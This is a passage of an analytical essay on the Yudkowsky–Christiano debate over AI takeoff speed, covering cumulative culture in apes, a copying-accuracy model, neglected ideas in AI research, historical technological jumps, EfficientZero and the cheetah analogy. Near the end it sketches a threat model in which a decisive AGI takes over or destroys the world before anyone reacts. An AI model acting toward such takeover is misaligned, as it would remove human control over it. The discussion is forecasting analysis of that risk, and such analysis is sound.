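Yudkowsky's argument allows for some delay, since he says that inventions such as writing and science needed no new brain tissue. In his conversations with Ngo, he added that he had seen papers suggesting that natural selection acted very fast over the last few thousand years, so he wouldn't rule out real changes in how people thought during that time. He acknowledged that this made his picture more gradual than the one in his 2013 paper. He also argued that humans are only barely intelligent enough for science, because if less intelligence had been enough, less intelligent people would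 have developed it earlier. Ngo thought the same reasoning applied to civilisation, and that many of its key inventions didn't demand much intelligence. Unlike relativity, a better spear or plough can come from tinkering.

Yudkowsky's second reply explains the delay well. The first species to cross a threshold is only just above it, so it progresses slowly. But if so, general minds existed for nearly 300,000 years before they had most of their effect, which makes the human case a poor model of a sudden takeoff. An AI at the same level might be just as slow if it had to discover everything for itself, but it would not have to, because people have already written down much of what they discovered.

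### When culture overtook genes

The delay also bears on the 14 September exchange about when cultural change overtook genetic change. Yudkowsky asked for the date of the crossover, meaning to show that the comparison was meaningless. In Christiano's model the question has an answer, because total progress is the sum of two contributions and the faster-growing one eventually overtakes the other, but the crossover would have been easy to miss.

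Suppose, using invented numbers, that genes improved hominids' abilities by one unit every thousand years, while the amount culture added per thousand years doubled every 100,000 years. The crossover was the point at which culture added as much as genes. A million years before it, culture added about a thousandth of a unit per thousand years. At 100,000 years before, culture added half a unit, so the total was 1.5. The total was 2 at the crossover, 3 after another 100,000 years, and 1,025 a million years after the crossover. It rose smoothly through the crossover and became enormous only long afterwards.

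The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues argue that a combination of cognitive, social and ecological factors took human ancestors into what he calls "a regime of cumulative cultural evolution" well over a million years ago. Henrich warns against looking for a single cause such as language or tools. If they are right about the date, culture mattered for a very long time before it transformed the planet, as Christiano's model would lead us to expect.

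But Henrich also says that our ancestors had to cross an evolutionary valley, a stretch in which each intermediate step leaves an animal worse off. Large brains use a lot of energy, and a brain that is good at learning from others makes up for this only if the others know something worth learning. They won't know much until many of them have such brains. Most lineages never cross the valley. This supports Yudkowsky's belief in thresholds, although this one depends as much on a mind's surroundings as on its design.

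Yudkowsky is right that the two speeds are hard to measure, since nobody can say how many improvements to a stone axe equal one more millilitre of brain. Adding them together is also too simple, because culture changed which genes were useful. Once people depended on learned skills, those who learned well probably had more surviving children. The crossover may therefore have been a long period in which each process sped up the other, with no single date.

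### Apes and young children

The cultural explanation predicts that young children, who have had little time to absorb culture, should reason about objects roughly as well as apes but be much better at learning from people. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, the battery had sixteen tasks, divided into physical and social scales. The physical tasks included finding hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

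On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials, and the orangutans in 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded in about 74 per cent, and both apes in roughly a third. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that many people conclude from this that human physical reasoning at the children's age is still about what it was in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

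The result fits the cultural explanation, but it may be weaker evidence about brains than it seems. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The testers were people, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to eighteen macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. If monkeys can match chimpanzees on these tasks, a chimpanzee matching a toddler does not show that the two reason equally well, since the tasks may be too easy to reveal important differences.

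In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cultural accumulation with a three-stage puzzle box. Each stage was harder than the one before and gave a better reward, and a player had to solve one stage before attempting the next. The researchers gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. After two and a half hours, five of the eight groups of children had at least two members who had reached it.

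The children explained the box to each other, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received the most help tended to get furthest. Dean and colleagues saw nothing similar among the chimpanzees or monkeys. This supports the cultural explanation more directly than Herrmann's result does, because it ties the children's success to teaching and imitation. But it is a correlation, and children who understood the box better may also have been easier to teach.

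### Do chimpanzees build on what they learn?

Later studies have narrowed the gap. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and fourteen others learned by watching. This result challenges the sceptics' view, described in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, that an individual chimpanzee could probably work out most of what chimpanzees learn from each other, given enough time.

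The evidence on whether chimpanzees improve a skill they already have is more mixed. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes a study in which researchers trained chimpanzees in a laborious way to get food out of a box, then had a high-ranking female demonstrate a quicker one. While the old method still worked, only a small minority switched. When the researchers made it much less efficient, most did. After the researchers restored the original arrangement, the majority of those that had switched combined old and new actions.

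*Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees* reports something similar with a simpler task. Five chimpanzees that had been drinking from a bottle by dipping a tube into it switched to sucking through the tube after watching another chimpanzee do so. They seemed to copy when they were dissatisfied with their own method, without needing to judge that the other was better. People do this too, but a species that changes its methods only when they fail will improve them slowly. Chimpanzees in the study had discovered both techniques on their own, so the experiment tests whether they will change a habit, not whether they can go beyond what one animal could invent.

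Control groups present a further difficulty. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* discusses an experiment in which five chimpanzees, with no one to copy, invented only part of a sequence for making and using a tool. The paper also points out that some animals in a group that had seen no demonstration eventually found the whole sequence, which weakens the first result as evidence that the full sequence needs social learning.

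Field researchers tend to credit chimpanzees with more than laboratory researchers do. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the case that the primatologist Christophe Boesch made after thirty years of studies in the wild. He compared nut-cracking, honey extraction and termite fishing at several sites, and argued that local groups had added techniques to a repertoire that all chimpanzees share. Nobody saw the groups add these techniques, so he inferred the history from present differences. Some scholars extend the claim to monkeys, and *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports tentative evidence in bighorn sheep. After people moved herds to new land, the sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades their descendants migrated further and became better at finding fresh grass.

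If chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, humans did not evolve the capacity from nothing. The biological change would then be more gradual, which fits Christiano's view. But the difference in results would be harder to explain, since chimpanzees would have some ability to accumulate culture and yet have accumulated almost nothing by human standards. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees*, the main remaining differences are accurate imitation and the scale and speed at which people experiment and spread what they find.

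### Ngo's question about simple changes

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution left an easy gain unused, as Christiano supposes. Ngo puts the chance at 50 per cent. He thinks chimpanzees already have fairly good memory, abstraction and social understanding but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has anything like an early form of language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words.

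Discussing the post, Shah objected that simple changes obviously exist, since humans evolved. Ngo answered that he meant changes that moderately strong selection for early culture could produce in about 100,000 years, far less than the time since the split from chimpanzees. He also imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, and leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expected it to be smoother, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

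Ngo considers three explanations for why other species have so little culture, and he stresses that his estimates are very rough.

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What he thinks it implies |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% | AI abilities might increase quickly |
| Selection does not directly favour it in those animals | 45% | Fits Christiano's reply best |
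| It is too complex for those animals to acquire | 15% | Evidence for a fast takeoff |

Selection might ignore culture because an individual can't use it alone. A new word is useless without a listener, and listeners have to worry that speakers will deceive them or not return favours. But Ngo notes that many kinds of altruism have overcome similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and that Laland suggests language did too. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved altruism but not early culture, if early culture would have been even more useful. He still gives this explanation the most weight, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

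The idea that culture is too complex for other animals rests mainly on how children learn language. If the ability to learn language builds on earlier improvements in general thinking, a species must have those improvements before it can get much further. Similarly, in AI, a skill might become easy to add only after a system has several others, even if developers wanted that skill all along.

Ngo assigns a total of 55 per cent to the two explanations that he takes as support for rapid progress. His estimates therefore count slightly against Christiano's reply, but they are too rough for a ten-point difference to mean much.

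### The arithmetic of copying

Ngo's strongest support for the view that culture is not useful until other skills improve comes from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately learners copy. Suppose one animal invents a skill, another learns it, a third learns it from the second, and so on. Let *f* be the chance that each learner gets it right. The chance that the skill reaches at least the *n*th learner is *f* to the power *n*, so the expected number of animals in the chain, including the inventor, is

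1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*).

Raising copying accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the expected length of the chain from ten animals to twenty, while the same five-point improvement from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens it only from 2 to about 2.2. A lineage whose accuracy improves at a steady rate can therefore gain little for a long time and then a great deal.

Longer chains would still only make culture larger. For it to grow for ever, skills must lead to other skills. Suppose, again with invented values, that in each generation a group keeps a share *f* of its skills, each skill has a 7 per cent chance of leading to a new one, and an average of 0.04 new skills appear independently of existing ones. A group with *S* skills will then have, on average, (*f* + 0.07)*S* + 0.04 in the next generation.

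| Chance of a correct copy | Expected chain | Skills the group ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 92% | 12.5 | 4 |
| 95% | 20 | no limit; grows 2% per generation |

Above 93 per cent, the group gains skills faster than it loses them. With generations of 25 years, a group at 95 per cent doubles its stock about every 875 years. If it starts with 1.3 skills, it has more than 60,000 after 12,500 years, while a group at 90 per cent still has 1.3.

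Suppose somebody had bred these animals for accurate copying and improved their accuracy by one percentage point every thousand years. During the twelve thousand years it took accuracy to rise from 80 to 92 per cent, the stock of skills would rise only from 0.3 to about 2. Once accuracy passed 93 per cent, the stock would grow without limit. A process that rewards culture from the start can therefore produce an abrupt outcome even when the trait it selects for changes smoothly. This weakens Christiano's reply, which relies on evolution having rewarded something other than culture. The pattern matches the chain reaction that Yudkowsky used as a comparison, except that here we can say what is multiplying.

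The model is not evidence that apes were ever just below such a threshold, and real copying differs from it in important ways. Learners usually have more than one adult to watch. If a learner can copy two skilled adults, and each gives an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of failure falls from 10 to 1 per cent and the expected chain grows from ten to a hundred. A larger group can therefore lengthen the chain, as better brains can. Ngo mentions a related idea from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, that hominid brains grew because they had to cope with larger groups.

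Copying accuracy also depends on the skill. Excavations show that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, or some 160 generations. A single chain of learners, each copying the one before, would need accuracy above 99 per cent to be expected to last that long. So either chimpanzees copy simple skills very reliably, helped by having many others to learn from, or they keep rediscovering this one. The practice would be hard to explain if they were poor copyists in general, so they more likely struggle with skills that have many steps.

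### What is left of the step for AI

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human-written text, so they begin with access to knowledge that took hominids more than a million years to accumulate. If learning to use a shared store of knowledge caused the human jump, AI has already taken much of that step while its systems were still weak. AI systems can learn culture from humans, and Ngo told Yudkowsky that hominids would have developed more gradually if they too had had another intelligent species to learn it from.

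*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes a similar case in terms of resources. Before culture, most of what an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Culture preserved that learning, which made a vast amount of earlier experience easy to use. The essay argues that AI research is unlikely to have a comparable untapped gain of roughly a billionfold. Developers train most new models from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last, so reusing the earlier computation would give only a modest speedup.

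*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that this explanation of the human jump is less secure than it looks. Modern people are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but that ability could have evolved later, in response to a culture that already existed, rather than causing the jump. The essay compares this to chihuahuas, which are much more docile than wolves, though nobody thinks the first chihuahuas had a hidden reserve of docility that explains how they came about.

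Text may also leave out part of what people pass on. Yudkowsky told Ngo that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and that a country without those lineages can spend heavily on universities and journals and still get little science. If he is right, a system that has read every paper still lacks something important, and its abilities could rise abruptly once it learned the missing part. A system that can practise research and see what works may be able to learn it.

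Yudkowsky answered Ngo more directly by arguing that AI has advantages that humans lacked. People can't enlarge their brains or join them together, whereas developers may be able to run more and more of an AI. He compared this to communication between humans, "but squared". Ngo replied that giving a neural network more computing power after its training was still difficult. Yudkowsky expected people to replace any design with that weakness before general intelligence became practical. He also argued from the example of culture that if human history contained a threshold nobody would have guessed, the history of AI will probably contain some too, and that it looks smooth now only because we don't know the details.

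The copying model gives some idea of what such a threshold might be. Developers can duplicate a trained network exactly, so *f* is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the length of a chain. Every copy has what the original learned in training, while each human expert has to spend twenty years learning. But copying a system that has learned only from human text adds workers without adding new knowledge. For a second jump, AI systems would have to discover things themselves and pass them on.

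If no skills are lost, however, accuracy no longer sets a threshold. The stock grows as soon as each skill has any chance of leading to another, and the rate of growth equals that chance. At 0.1 per cent per round the stock doubles in about 700 rounds, and at 1 per cent in about 70. Developers could watch that rate rise from almost nothing, as Christiano expects. The time they would have depends on the length of a round, which was about 25 years for hominids and might be a few days for machines.

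## Whether AI researchers could overlook what evolution overlooked

Even if Christiano is right that evolution left a simple change in apes unmade for millions of years because nothing rewarded it, his conclusion that AI progress will be smooth needs the further premise that developers will find each simple, powerful improvement at about the time it becomes available. Developers do want useful systems, but they could still miss an easy way of getting them for decades. If they find one ten years late, they will have far more computing power to use it with, and AI could improve very abruptly.

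Ngo poses this premise as the second of two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asking whether humans will "continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to our AIs". He put the chance at 30 per cent, and gave 50 per cent to his first question, whether simple changes would make animals much better at culture. Christiano's reply depends on both answers being yes. Ngo doesn't multiply his figures, but if the two answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15 per cent.

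Asking whether developers will find all the improvements promptly sets a stricter test than gradual takeoff requires. If they find nine promptly and a tenth late, takeoff could still be gradual, as long as the tenth is not enormous. Christiano's argument mainly requires the late improvements to be small, and Ngo's 30 per cent is not an estimate of how likely that is.

Researchers can miss an improvement because nobody thinks of it, or because the academic mainstream dismisses it. Ngo suspects we would not have predicted that cultural learning would hugely benefit chimpanzees if we had never seen an example of it. AI researchers have an advantage over evolution, because they can look at people and see which abilities a general mind has. But Ngo notes that we have learned little from this example about how or why human intelligence works, so he thinks we are reasonably likely to overlook some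 of the larger ideas.

### The neglect of neural networks

Ngo's example of a dismissed idea is the neural network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest kind of network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. No choice of weights can make it switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed *t* by itself, and *t* couldn't be negative, or the perceptron would switch on with no input. With both inputs on, the total would then be more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron would switch on when it should stay off. A middle layer of units solves the problem, but no method of training one was widely known at the time.

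Ngo says that the field of AI dismissed the potential of neural networks after the book came out. Interest revived in the 1980s, faded, and became general only after 2012, so the mainstream can be wrong for decades about the design that the leading systems now use. This history is weaker evidence that a late discovery produces a jump. Nobody could have trained a useful large network on the computers of 1975, so for much of that time the doubters were missing little. The relevant delay is the time between when an idea would first have worked well and when people used it. For neural networks that was probably a matter of years, and the same may be true of reasoning models, the language models that work through a problem at length before answering.

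### Leaving the details to an optimiser

Ngo expected Christiano to answer that fields of technology have often overlooked big ideas, and that discovering them has rarely caused sharp changes in the measures people care about. He thinks AI differs from other fields because people choose only the overall plan of a modern system, and gradient descent works out the details.

Growth in computing power can shrink or enlarge the jump in ability that a new idea brings, depending on whether the idea replaces computing power or multiplies its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea adds 10 units of ability. It doubles the ability of a system that already gets 10 units from its computing power, but adds only 1 per cent to that of a system that gets 1,000. Now suppose instead that ability is the square root of computing power, and that a new idea raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. With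 100 units of computing power, the idea raises ability from 10 to about 16. With a million units, it raises ability from 1,000 to about 4,000, so the idea brings a much bigger jump if people find it late, when they have more computing power.

Ngo's best guess, which he calls very uncertain, is that AI used to be like the first case, when researchers built a lot of knowledge about each task into their programs by hand. He thinks it may have become more like the second as they accepted the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge. If so, bridges and steamships are poor comparisons for AI. Ngo would look instead at fields where an essential resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing, but he has not made that comparison.

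In September, Christiano had pointed out a limit on this kind of jump. A project can easily spend a hundred times more than its predecessor when that means spending $1 million. This is harder at $100 million, and he expected it at $10 billion only for the most important tasks. As budgets approach that limit, fewer people will be able to suddenly give a neglected idea a hundred times more computing power. But an idea that works better at large scale would still have a large effect if somebody found it after budgets had grown.

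Ngo also thinks researchers are more likely to miss something because they do not understand what their optimiser builds. They cannot tell how a network works by reading its parameters, and they know little about what gradient descent is doing when it changes them. Their high-level hunches about what would help therefore have little connection with what makes the network work. However, they can try thousands of variations and keep the ones that score well, without knowing why those variations work.

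Ngo's most direct objection to the disanalogy, though, is that scoring well is not the same as being useful. Developers want useful systems, but gradient descent improves whatever score they give it, and they may find it hard to provide good feedback or build the right training environments. Ngo can imagine them creating general AI by training on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need high intelligence, and hoping that the skills carry over. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-3, which it trained to predict the next piece of a text. Usefulness would then be a by-product of selection for something else, as technology was in evolution. Christiano's own principle, that a process improves smoothly on what it rewards but can jump on other things, would predict jumps in usefulness.

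Christiano argues that the research community as a whole does not work like a single training run. People look at each finished system, keep what is useful and change the training if they are disappointed. Ngo finds this plausible as a description of the past. But he compares it with failures to make AI do what its developers intend, which had so far appeared only in isolated settings but which many people expect to become more serious as systems become more general. Developers also correct their training only between systems, so if each new system uses several times as much computing power as the last, a lot can change before they see the result.

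### A world without secrets

On 15 September, Yudkowsky objected that the essay, if he understood it, assumes AI will contain no overlooked "secrets" of the kind Thiel describes. On his reading, many powerful organisations must know the path to general AI and how profitable each step will be, and must invest in each step as soon as it pays. Yudkowsky had written fiction set in such a world, where forecasting markets predict a pandemic and vaccine factories are ready before it arrives. He thought the response to Covid-19 showed that the real world is not like this.

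Five days later Yudkowsky made the same point with the stock market. Share prices were falling over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had been reading about for several weeks. Far more people can trade shares than can build a chip factory, he argued, so if investors react late even in financial markets, it is hard to see why they must be early in AI. Christiano replied that the American market had opened 1.5 per cent below Friday's close, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky called a fall of that size close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings in shares close to Evergrande.

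In Yudkowsky's examples from technology, heavy spending across a broad field did not mean that many people were attempting a particular thing within it. People were spending plenty of money on ways of travelling, but hardly any of it on anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Armies were spending heavily on research while Fermi's team built the first atomic pile. Companies were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky knew of no other medium-sized team, with about fifteen people and a large company's chips, trying to build something like AlphaGo. A trillion dollars might therefore go into AI while the decisive system begins as an odd prototype outside the mainstream.

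Christiano thinks these examples show that jumps happen where few people are working. Before DeepMind, individual programmers had written the best Go programs, and he said there had been "extremely little investment" in improving them. His best guess was that DeepMind's Go programs had ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which he compared to what generally happens when a big organisation takes over something hobbyists used to do.

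The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered commercially, and by then aviation had become an industry. Cotra told Yudkowsky that flight altitude could jump overnight because hardly anyone was competing to improve it, whereas many people cared about the cost of travelling a mile, which the first flight did not change. The atomic bomb is closer to what Yudkowsky fears. But Christiano thought it no coincidence that the country that built it accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions, though the bomb project took only a couple of per cent of that.

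### Crowded fields

In November Christiano stated the principle behind these answers in two parts. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump surprises him. And if solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He stressed that these are claims about what typically happens. They make jumps in valuable fields unlikely but don't rule them out.

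He also gave rough numbers for the principle. In September he told Yudkowsky that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that helped as much as spending four times more on computing. Machine translation was already fairly crowded, and he guessed that the biggest gain a newcomer could make there was below tenfold and falling. For tasks that could transform the world, he guessed it was below twofold.

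Yudkowsky and Christiano then checked one case, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers had matched earlier translation systems with about a hundred times less computation for English to German and about ten times less for English to French. Christiano had expected a smaller improvement and said he was still surprised. He counted this against his view, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he maintained that such improvements get smaller as a field grows, and that transformers were a smaller one than AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew people into the field in 2012. Yudkowsky expected that general AI would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. He was less sure that anybody was paying enough people to look for them.

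Shulman supported Christiano by arguing that thousands or millions of people have contributed to technology, including computer science, and that their ideas have mostly been small enough to add up to fairly steady progress. He already expected very fast progress towards the end, once AI was helping to design both chips and software. He thought a huge jump from one algorithm at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle", so forecasts that include one should be given a much lower probability.

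Yudkowsky's secrets weaken the second part of Christiano's principle most. People compete for profits only if they can see them, and they may not see the value of a neglected idea until somebody tries it. In November Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-3 must understand text well enough to make excellent translation possible, and that people could fail to notice this for an arbitrarily long time. Christiano answered that higher stakes attract more speculative investment, including in ideas that look unlikely to work. He also asked why such a surprise should be about 50 per cent likely for world-transforming AI when Yudkowsky would give it less than 10 per cent in translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed.

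### Counting the jumps in history

Christiano is confident that jumps are rare partly because of research by AI Impacts, the group whose data Shulman also cited. In 2020 it finished a study of just under forty technological trends, some covering centuries. It measured each advance by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by fifty at once, the jump counted as about twenty-five years of progress. The study classed jumps of ten or more years of progress as discontinuities, and those of a hundred or more as large discontinuities.

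Ten events clearly exceeded the hundred-year threshold. They include the first pyramid, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as any before it. About a third of the trends had at least one large discontinuity, but the researchers had deliberately looked for trends where people suspected discontinuities, so the share among technologies in general should be lower.

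Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. The energy released per unit weight of explosive had been rising so slowly that the first bombs represented several thousand years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though their evidence on cost was weak. That finding fits what Shulman said about the price of destruction.

Several of the other jumps also fit Christiano's view, because they happened in measures that few people cared about. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship, and it lost its owners a great deal of money. Other jumps, such as the transatlantic telegraph cable, are harder for him to explain. Merchants and governments badly wanted faster news from across the Atlantic, and the cable cut the delay from more than a week to minutes. Messages had previously gone by ship, and better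 ships could never have matched that speed.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how the size of steamships was relevant to AI. Whether an undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist on affordable computers is a fact about computation, and he saw no reason why it should depend on how bridges developed. He thought the abilities of humans and of GPT-3 were much better evidence. Ngo thought the record of past technologies might still show how hard the world is to master and how competitive innovation is. Yudkowsky compared the study to trying to predict, at the dawn of the hominids, whether any species would ever leave the atmosphere, based on the heights at which various animals fly.

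Bensinger is right if the question is whether such an algorithm exists. But a jump also requires that nobody has already built a slightly worse version. That depends on how research works, and the historical record is about how research works. The study is good evidence that people usually make discoveries in small steps but sometimes in large ones.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky posted a paper about EfficientZero, a program from a mostly academic team that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play per game. If the claims were true, he wrote, they struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI. EfficientZero learned from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, 2,000 times as many. MuZero had also reached higher scores, however, and Yudkowsky said he did not know how many frames it would have needed to match EfficientZero.

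Shah pointed out that the paper's headline result was a little under a threefold improvement in score. Yudkowsky thought scores were the wrong measure and wanted to know how much more play the older method would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the natural comparison. The pseudonymous writer Gwern then estimated that an efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play.

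Christiano guessed that the best methods on this benchmark had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. He also examined how EfficientZero worked. MuZero learns to predict the rewards its moves will bring, and searches ahead through possible moves. The previous record holder, SPR, came from a smaller academic group. It did not search ahead, but it learned to predict much more about what would happen next, so it learned more from each frame. EfficientZero combined the two approaches and added some other known techniques. Christiano thought that an expert asked beforehand would have expected this to work.

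Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher in the chat, called the combination very obvious and was confused that DeepMind hadn't tried it. She asked a friend there and learned that DeepMind had tried it before it was concentrating on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and apparently ignored it for a while. DeepMind published a similar method at about the same time as EfficientZero, in which the same combination roughly doubled MuZero's efficiency.

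Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that this counted against smooth progress, because DeepMind had missed an easy gain even though it believed that learning efficiently and doing well at games like Atari were steps towards general AI. Christiano replied that neither DeepMind nor anybody else cared much about learning an Atari game in two hours. Yudkowsky said that if people could neglect this line of research for two years, they might also neglect the one that leads to the decisive system. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on that system coming from the mainstream. Christiano said it did, more or less, and that he expected the field that produced it to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. He said the area of Atari research that EfficientZero belonged to was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to AI that transforms the world.

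Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument had not stopped as soon as the estimate fell to a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and posed no challenge to Christiano's view, although a tenfold gain could have supported his own. On 26 November Christiano wrote that three separate findings had matched his view's predictions, and that the case would have counted against him if only one had matched. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point", meaning that the evidence had shifted the odds a little towards Christiano. He blamed himself for rushing in with an exciting result without allowing for how often such results turn out to be less than they seem.

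Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought the point was small. Gwern's figure was only an estimate, and Christiano said that such results matter as part of a large set of cases. Yudkowsky agreed, because even in a world of sudden jumps, nothing dramatic happens in most weeks. He said that in such a world Christiano would keep winning small points, and Yudkowsky would win back larger ones every year or two.

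Christiano said he might give a 10 per cent chance to the kind of event Yudkowsky was citing. Suppose Yudkowsky gives it 20 per cent. When such an event happens, the odds favouring Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's double. When it doesn't, they shift towards Christiano's by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. About six results without such an event therefore cancel one with it, and a single case of either kind should not settle much. Comparing the two views this way works only if both sides agree beforehand on which results to count.

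A portfolio of benchmarks might still miss the case that worries Yudkowsky most. He told Karnofsky that the world was more likely to end because of an innovation that made some step possible for the first time than because of a tenfold gain. In the scenario he was sketching, the paper that leads to disaster reports what looks like a 20 per cent improvement, and another project uses it to make a system keep learning while it runs, which had never worked before.

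## When general intelligence starts to pay: the cheetah example

Shortly before noon on 4 November, with the argument about EfficientZero unresolved, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano argue about past events instead. He said these were concrete and could often be checked in more detail than either of them already knew. Christiano agreed. He was more worried about letting Yudkowsky choose what to predict, since the results might depend on who knew more about a subject. They spent most of the next hour on human evolution.

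By then Yudkowsky could state Christiano's reply himself. Evolution is much stupider than a human investor, and people running the genomes would have copied whatever worked, so hominid brains would have developed among competitors instead of alone. Christiano did not see why he had to explain humans away, because their evolution looked nothing like Yudkowsky's forecast either. Yudkowsky admitted that he also dismisses part of the human example, since he often has to tell people that human kindness is no reason to expect kind AI. Both men therefore need a reason for accepting some lessons from human evolution and rejecting others.

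Yudkowsky had already accepted that evolution could neither look ahead nor imitate. He used the cheetah example to try to show that his argument would hold even if evolution could have done both.

### G and the owner of Cheetahs Inc.

In his conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky describes brains as factories for a mysterious product he calls G. Animals can turn G into other things, but they need a great deal of it before those things are better than what their competitors have. His example is speed. A thousand years ago, the fastest animals on Earth were still cheetahs and peregrine falcons, although humans had been producing G for a very long time. People did not build engines that could outrun a cheetah until much later.

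He then imagines an economy centred on sprinting. One firm, Cheetahs Inc., owns the cheetahs, and a human investor runs it in place of natural selection. This investor can copy competitors and put money into anything with easily predictable returns. Yudkowsky thinks he would still ignore humans. He would look enviously at falcons and spend his money on muscles and tendons, which he knows will work. Before about 10,000 years ago, he would have wondered what was so exciting about a species that was not even the fastest runner. (Yudkowsky sets aside endurance running, which humans are good at.)

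The example matters because Christiano expects progress to be smooth when people select for usefulness. If G is useless in small amounts, selecting for usefulness does not make progress smooth, since the money goes to specialised systems until a general one is nearly strong enough to win everywhere. Yudkowsky concluded that the world could end without general AI ever attracting much investment, because the systems leading up to the decisive one would be poor robots.

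How much the example proves depends partly on the investor. Yudkowsky makes him average, so he backs whatever is winning now. The owner of Cheetahs Inc. could not know that a general mind is possible and ends up dominating everything else, but AI developers do. An owner who had already seen apes take over one planet might well put some money into them.

Judging hominids by running speed also misses an earlier benefit of general intelligence. Yudkowsky himself had argued in 2013 that hominid brains kept growing because the benefits of extra thinking outweighed the drawbacks. General intelligence was therefore helping hominids get food and keep their children alive long before it made them fast. An investor looking for animals that were spreading into new places would have noticed *Homo erectus* in Java and China more than a million years ago, but might not have been very impressed, because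 hominids remained few until farming began.

### Matching hominids to AI systems

Christiano at first could not tell how the parts of the analogy corresponded. He asked whether G wouldn't help improve muscles and tendons, and said that nobody was investing in better cheetahs. Yudkowsky answered that the natural selection of cheetahs was investing in them. Christiano then proposed a mapping, which Yudkowsky accepted step by step.

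| Evolution | AI development |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes cheetahs faster | Some people tinker with robots to make them more profitable |
| Natural selection makes hominids smarter | Other people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| The cheetah line does not copy hominids, because hominids are slow | Robot-makers do not copy AGI, because early AGIs are poor robots |
| Humans become smart enough to build cars | An AGI becomes smart enough to make more profitable robots |

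Next he wrote the human ancestors as a sequence, H(1) to H(n), and the AI systems as a matching sequence, AGI(1) to AGI(n). H(n) is the species that builds cars, and AGI(n) is the system that takes over the world. Yudkowsky asked whether H(n) also destroys the world at once, before anything as slow as the owner of Cheetahs Inc. can react. Christiano accepted that for the sake of the analogy.

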